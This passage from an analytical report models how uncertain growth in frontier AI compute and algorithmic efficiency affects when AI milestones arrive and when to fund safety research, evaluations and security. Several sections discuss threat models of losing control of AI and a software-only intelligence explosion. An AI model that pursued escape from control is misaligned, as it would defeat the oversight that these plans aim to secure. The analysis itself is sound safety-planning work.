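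| 3.33× | June 2031 | October 2029 | April 2028 |

If efficiency is certain to grow 3× a year, the three compute curves give dates within nine months of each other. If it could grow by 1.6× to 10× a year, the range widens to almost three and a half years. For this capability, the date depends much more on the rate of algorithmic progress than on the choice between a straight line and a kinked one.

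The two growth rates are not independent, although the table treats them that way. Researchers usually estimate efficiency growth as the part of capability growth that compute doesn't explain. If compute grew more slowly than they thought, efficiency must have grown faster, and the sum changes little. Fast growth in both, or slow growth in both, is therefore less likely than it would be if the rates were independent.

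However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale. A widely used estimate puts the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been only 20-fold. Most of the measured gain at 2023 scale came from switching from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. If new algorithms help mainly in larger runs, slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains, and both would delay the crossing date.

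### The delays from a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out what such a double slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that efficiency improves through experiments that themselves need compute. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute. Under steady growth, this gives

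growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Here e, estimated at about 0.45, is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute. r is the growth in efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

To check that e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. But most of the time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models,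 and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Compute then grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives about two years later than it would if the past compute trend continued. For month-long tasks at the same reliability, the date moves from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years.

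The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown has much effect. The delays also depend heavily on e. When Whitfill and colleagues let e fall as compute grows, as the levelling-off suggests it might, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, which is fair because the forecast is based on one company's spending plans.

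A newer trend fits their model poorly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR figures in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days from 2023. Public estimates show no matching acceleration in training compute. Developers may have moved compute into reinforcement learning, which would fit the model if the shift raised efficiency only once. Alternatively, research may have become more productive for reasons the model leaves out.

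### Could software progress speed up on its own?

Whitfill and colleagues leave research labour out of their model and assume that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems that do AI research improve algorithms fast enough to speed up progress even if compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that hardware limits would then no longer stop AI from becoming very powerful very quickly. A dangerous capability could arrive years before compute reached the level a forecaster had associated with it.

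Adding human researchers to the model changes little. In a rough calculation, Whitfill and colleagues found that halving compute growth would then cut growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that the number of researchers grows at a fixed rate, whereas automated researchers would become more numerous and capable as algorithms improved.

The disagreement is over whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Whitfill wrote with Cheryl Wu, estimated this with two models. In one, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so a software-only acceleration was plausible. In the other, which allowed for experiments that grow along with the largest AI models, extra labour was of little use without extra compute. Their data were too limited for them to choose between the two.

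Two papers from late 2026 try to measure how close an acceleration is. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

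The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency grows 3× a year. If it grew 10× a year, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would be about 7%, which is below the engineers' estimate. The conclusion therefore depends on the efficiency growth rate, whose uncertainty also widened the range of dates.

Tadepalli reaches a less reassuring result with a model in which AI must improve in two ways, by doing a larger share of research tasks and by doing each task with less compute. Progress accelerates only if the return to research effort exceeds one for both. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both exceed one in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Because the model leaves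 out experimental compute, the bottleneck that Whitfill and colleagues treat as decisive, its results can't be used to refute their argument.

Direct evidence from inside AI companies is limited. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures suggest that researchers find AI useful, but neither measures whether algorithms are improving faster as a result.

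The assumption that compute limits research seems defensible for the next year or two, but it is harder to defend over the period in which the longest delays occur. In the slowdown scenario, AI can do week-long tasks several years before it can reliably do month-long ones, yet its research labour does not speed up algorithmic progress during those years, and a seven-year delay requires this to hold throughout.

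## When to spend on safety if compute growth is uncertain

The simplest rule for timing safety work is to pick a date by which compute is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, and start early enough to finish by then. Suppose a two-year safety project must finish before training compute reaches 10²⁹ FLOP, and there is a 10% chance that compute will reach that level by a certain date. The planner starts two years before that date and accepts a 10% chance of finishing late.

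The table applies this rule to several growth models. The random walks start in July 2026 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest run known at that time, and have yearly noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The fixed trend passes through the same level a year earlier, when that run set the record.

| Growth model | 10% chance of crossing by | Start, with a two-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 5.26× a year | late October 2028 | late October 2026 |
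| Random walk, 4.35× a year | late January 2029 | late January 2027 |
| Random walk, 3.33× a year | early July 2029 | early July 2027 |
| 4.35×, growth rate wanders | late December 2028 | late December 2026 |
| 4.35×, drift estimated from six yearly steps | early December 2028 | early December 2026 |
| 4.35×, with a 25% chance of a ceiling below 10²⁹ | early March 2029 | early March 2027 |
| Fixed trend, 4.35× a year | mid-2028 | mid-2026 |

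The start date varies by a little over eight months across the three growth rates, although the median crossing dates vary by nearly 14 months. Slower growth spreads the possible crossing dates more widely, so the early quantile falls further ahead of the median. Allowing for a possible ceiling delays the start by only about a month. Under the fixed trend, the apparent standstill since mid-2025 is temporary, so the start comes seven months earlier than under a random walk with the same growth rate.

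GPT-6 Astra's undisclosed training compute matters almost as much as the growth rate. If the model used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the top of the range estimated earlier, the random walk at 4.35× a year has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold by mid-June 2028. That also moves the start of safety spending about seven months earlier.

The right quantile depends on how much worse it is to finish late than early. If each month early causes a loss of c and each month late causes a loss of k, the expected loss is lowest when the probability of being late is c/(c + k). Using the 10% quantile therefore implies that a month late is nine times as bad as a month early. A planner who thought it was 99 times as bad would use the 1% quantile and start another seven months earlier.

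The lead time may be less certain than the growth rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates a lead time for a scenario in which a regulator caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. That takes at least 17 months, even if the developer devotes all its compute to safety. The figure rests on a guess about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms. If the research were half as productive, the lead time would double to 34 months and safety work would have to start 17 months earlier, which is twice the shift across the three growth rates.

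### Irreversible spending and irreversible harm

The lead-time rule leaves out the value of keeping a choice open. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat the chance to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Investing money that can't be recovered gives up that option, so the project must be worth at least its cost plus the value of the option. In a standard example, the project's value follows geometric Brownian motion with a volatility of 20% a year, and the interest rate and the income lost by waiting are both 4%. The investor should then wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Higher volatility raises that multiple.

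Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had used related reasoning in 1974 to argue for caution about developing natural areas. Nobody can restore a valley after flooding it for a dam, so uncertainty about the valley's future value is a reason to preserve it, even if the dam looks slightly better on average. In both arguments, uncertainty is a reason to choose the action that leaves more options open. It is therefore a reason to delay irreversible spending, but also to act early to prevent irreversible harm.

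Safety research involves both kinds of irreversibility, but to different degrees. A funder can't recover salaries already paid but can stop paying them next year, so the irreversible commitment at any time is small. Research finished after a catastrophe, however, can't help prevent it. This favours starting early on a modest scale, provided the findings will still apply to later systems.

The case for waiting is stronger with evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A test written for one generation of models may be too easy for the next, and developers can often write and run a new one within months. But hiring evaluators and arranging their access to unreleased models takes longer and should start earlier.

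The case for acting early is strongest for security. A developer can't recall a stolen copy of an AI model, and it may be hard to secure a data centre after building it. Money spent on security can't be recovered either, but the developer would need most of the protection whichever growth model is right. The main uncertainty is when, so the money is less likely to be wasted than money spent on research into one type of AI model.

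### Two models of investment in AI itself

Two papers apply option theory to AI, but both study when to develop or launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Neither covers when to spend on safety work.

In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two rivals decide when to deploy AGI, which has an economic value V. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, while failure costs each rival D, whoever deployed. If the second mover gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

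leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it cancels when the rival compares the two. Rivals therefore deploy once V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the loss from a catastrophe, D, is. But the leader's expected payoff from deploying is positive only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10. A rival deploys when V reaches 2, although the leader's expected payoff is negative until V reaches 12. Doubling D raises the break-even threshold to 22 and leaves the deployment threshold at 2.

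For a given π, neither threshold depends on how V grows. But in the model, π rises with the time available for safety research, and faster growth leaves less time before V reaches the threshold. So how V grows still affects how safe deployment is and when it happens. Tan leaves the optimal date, and the value of waiting, to future work.

The result also assumes that a rival will deploy if the first developer waits. Without that assumption, waiting could prevent the catastrophe, and D would no longer cancel. If the assumption holds, someone planning safety work shouldn't count on developers to delay voluntarily when the work is late.

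Gries and Naudé model a single developer that can launch its AGI, continue research or abandon the project. Research costs accumulate with interest, while the profit available from an immediate launch rises and falls in random jumps. The developer launches when that profit reaches a threshold, which includes a margin for the value of waiting. More frequent or larger jumps could make the launch earlier or later. They can make it earlier if breakthroughs outweigh setbacks by enough, but the paper gives no numerical estimate.

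No study seems to have compared stochastic growth models on frontier compute, so there is no direct result on how much the choice of model would change the timing of investment in AI or safety.

### Spending down a safety fund

A more direct treatment of safety spending comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagine one funder who controls all the philanthropic money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and whatever remains earns a return. The stock of research R grows according to

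dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

where x is yearly spending on research. The exponent gives diminishing returns, so doubling the spending makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast. The second term means that existing research loses 3% of its value a year. Influence follows a similar equation, but it loses value much faster and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

The model treats the probability that AGI goes well as an S-shaped function of research and influence combined. The funder chooses a spending schedule that maximises this probability, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI. The default inputs include $4 billion of starting capital, a 20% yearly return that falls towards 8.5%, and a 2% discount rate for other catastrophes. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent only a few minutes on some of his estimates.

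The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund per year. Difficulty is defined by the chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately, which is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
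| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The article also gives 6.5% for the last case. All these rates exceed its estimate of actual spending at the time, which was at most 3% a year. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is expected in 2030 but slower spending if it is expected later, because the funder then does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the success curve.

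Spending the whole fund faster than others spent theirs would not always have helped much. The best schedule improved the outcome by 39% over spending a constant 4% a year in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

In this model, compute growth affects the best spending rate only through the date of AGI. Moving the median AGI date from 2030 to 2040 lowers that rate by 7 to 27 percentage points, depending on how hard the problem is. By rough interpolation, the 14-month gap between the median crossing dates under the three growth rates would change the spending rate by one to three points. A funder's view of the problem's difficulty could easily change it more.

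In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew most of the inputs at random instead of fixing them. The best constant spending rate fell to 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates come from few samples, and they assume the funder can hold back some money to spend once AGI is clearly close. They suit an uncertain planner better than the rates in the table, and they make a weaker case for spending quickly.

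The original inputs also show a risk of holding money. Cook and Corlouer estimated the wealth of the wider effective altruism community, which would supply the fund, at $32.3 billion. More than half of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which vanished when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. In the first version of the model, capital could fall only through spending, but the simulation lets investment returns turn negative.

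### Compute for safety during a rapid takeoff

Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* addresses a similar question about chips. A developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers over the 18 months after AI becomes able to automate software engineering. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance of losing control of AI is 75%, a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. A regulator minimises that chance while limiting delays and the value of services that customers lose.

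In this model, spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe more when it comes early. Customers give up the same amount of compute under each of three schedules, worth 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Holding safety's share of compute constant at 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Giving safety 26% of compute until capability is three-tenths of the way to its endpoint, and 5% after that, lowers it to 52%. A twelve-stage schedule that starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% halfway through lowers it to 51%.

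An equation for the ratio of safety compute to customer compute explains the result. When neither share is at a limit, the logarithm of the ratio changes each month by

2p − 2λ/A − G + 2r − q

where p is the growth rate of safety researchers' productivity, λ is the current monthly danger, A is all the danger still to come, G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate and q is the growth rate of service quality. Early knowledge protects against more of the remaining danger, which explains the term λ/A. Early compute is also cheaper to take from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and its models are less useful. Only growing productivity and discounting push the other way.

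Compute growth therefore strengthens the case for early spending. At the baseline growth rate of 4× a year, the ratio falls by 10.5% a month even without the terms for danger and service quality. If compute grew only 2.5× a year, as the global supply of chips has recently, the ratio would fall by 6.9% a month. But this assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount. If the part of safety research that uses compute improved with the square root of the amount, the effects of compute growth would cancel out.

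The paper's other main result is a funding threshold for deciding whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers sacrifices less value if the share of compute they would receive once development ends is above the threshold. The threshold is 63.5% in the baseline, and it stayed between 58.9% and 67.3% when Gan varied the growth rate of compute, the length of the takeoff and several assumptions about danger. A different assumption about how quickly extra services lose value to customers raised it to 240%. Since a share can't exceed 100%, taking the compute from capability research would then sacrifice less value in every case.

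Those tests show that an error in the growth rate hardly affects the threshold, but they don't include a random walk or a sudden slowdown. The model also doesn't cover the years before AI can automate software engineering, when most planners have to decide.

### The case for waiting

Later models may be better subjects for safety research. If a failure appears only in more capable systems, researchers studying today's models have to guess what it will look like, and their solutions may not work. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful.

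AI may also make the research cheaper. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Findings from later research also have fewer generations of models in which to become obsolete. But waiting leaves the earlier models unprotected, and a later pause cannot undo a catastrophe.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* argues for early spending, and productivity would have to rise quickly to reverse that conclusion. Safety's share would grow relative to customers' share only if productivity more than tripled over the 18 months, and even that might not be enough. Tools for automating research could raise productivity that much, but they would probably also speed up capability research, leaving less time to use the safety findings.

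Waiting for better tools saves money more reliably than it saves time. Suppose a two-year project would take only one year if it started a year from now. Both versions would finish on the same date, but the team that starts now could finish sooner by adopting the new tools halfway through. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if early work commits the team to an approach it would later have to abandon. But a funder with a fixed budget might get twice as much research by waiting, as long as the deadline is far enough away.

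Compute growth also makes it easier for a lab to work on safety before capability. Suppose a lab's development programme would use half its compute. If its compute grows 4× a year, starting the same programme a year late reduces that share to an eighth. Gan uses this to construct a policy in which the lab first devotes all its compute to safety, then follows the original development schedule a fixed number of months late. A delay frees less compute for safety when growth is slower. At 2× a year, the late lab would need a quarter of its compute for the programme.

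A funder could instead save money for the last few months before AGI. Cook and Corlouer modelled a six-month warning in which the funder could spend 10% of the fund. This improved the outcome by 36%, but it also raised the best spending rate before the warning. They assume that money buys very little extra research at that stage, partly because few people would have access to the relevant systems, so the funder needs to have built up knowledge and trust beforehand.

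### Choosing a start date without knowing the growth model

When to start a project can depend on the rule a planner uses. In one example, a two-year project must finish before training compute reaches 10²⁹ FLOP, and it can start in January 2027 or January 2028. The two growth models are random walks from the known record in July 2026, one at 5.26× a year and the other at 3.33×.

If work starts in 2027, the chance of finishing late is 17% under fast growth and 2% under slow growth. If it starts in 2028, the chances rise to 70% and 24%. Suppose that finishing late costs 100 units, and that starting in 2027 costs 30 units more than starting in 2028, when better tools will be available. The table shows the expected costs.

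| Start | Fast growth | Slow growth | Average, with a 20% chance of fast growth | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 47 | 32 | 35 | 8 | 47 |
| January 2028 | 70 | 24 | 33 | 23 | 70 |

Averaging over the growth models slightly favours waiting, but it would favour starting in 2027 if the planner put the chance of fast growth above 26%. The weights from the earlier comparison of trend curves are too uncertain to determine whether the chance is above that threshold.

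Minimax regret doesn't require weights on the growth models. Regret is the extra cost of an action compared with the best action under the same growth model. Starting early, in 2027, has a regret of 8 units if growth is slow, while starting late has a regret of 23 if growth is fast. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours 2027. Worst-case planning also favours 2027, because the highest possible cost is 47 units for starting early and 70 for starting late.

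Minimax regret and worst-case planning can also lead to different choices. If the extra cost of starting early were 45 units instead of 30, the largest regret would be 23 for starting early and 8 for starting late, so minimax regret would favour starting late. The highest cost would be 62 for starting early and 70 for starting late, so worst-case planning would still favour starting early.

Averaging over the growth models seems the best default when a planner can defend the weights, because it uses the evidence for each one. Minimax regret is a useful check when the weights are little better than guesses. Worst-case planning is the hardest to defend for compute growth, because its answer depends on the most extreme model on the list. Adding hyperbolic growth, for example, could determine the plan even though it fits the frontier data badly.

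An average can also hide large differences between results. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes economist Charles Jones's model of how much the United States should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, optimal spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did nothing to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending should be far higher than it is now. That is reasonable for a risk this large, but the average depends on how plausible he considers each set of inputs.

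*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* applies minimax regret to uncertainty about safety research. The regulator must divide compute before learning which of 13 sets of assumptions is true. In the ten sets where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the chance of catastrophe under the chosen rule is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best rule tested for that set. When safety work also advances capability, the gap can reach several points.

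### When better information is worth its cost

In the example with a 20% chance of fast growth, the best choice without more information is to start in 2028, at an expected cost of 33.2. A planner who could learn the true growth model first would start in 2027 under fast growth and in 2028 under slow growth. The expected cost would then be

0.2 × 47 + 0.8 × 24 = 28.6

Knowing the growth model is therefore worth 4.6 units, which is the most that any study of growth trends could be worth to the planner. This value peaks at about 6 units when the chance of fast growth is 26%, because the two start dates are then equally good. It falls as the planner becomes surer of either model.

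Real evidence about the growth rate is worth much less than certainty. Suppose developers disclosed enough to give an accurate figure for one more year of growth. If both growth rates were equally likely beforehand and yearly noise were 0.3 orders of magnitude, a forecaster using that figure would pick the right rate 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In the example, the figure would be worth only about 0.7 units. Reaching 90% accuracy would take about 15 years of such data, long after the decision had been made. Learning which growth rate is right is therefore a poor reason to delay safety work, though waiting for better research tools may be a good one.

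Information has no value for a decision if every growth model leads to the same action. In November 2026, the 10% rule gives the same answer under all three random walks for most projects. Those with lead times under two years can wait, and those with lead times over two years and eight months should already have started. The growth rate changes the answer only for projects in between. If GPT-6 Astra raised the record, or the fixed trend is right, some projects with shorter lead times should also have started.

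For projects near those limits, it may be more useful to study the lead time than the growth rate. If a pilot showed that a two-year project would take three years, that would settle the decision under all three growth rates. The growth rate matters more for work that depends directly on the amount of compute, such as deciding how large a secure data centre to build.

Gan's exercise gives another example of information that could change a decision. If customers can use all the compute freed at the end of development, learning whether safety work also advances capability would cut the largest regret from 5.9 percentage points to zero. Learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9, even though productivity has a large effect on the danger. Safety work that advances capability reduces both delay and the loss of services to customers, so the regulator can justify more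 of it.
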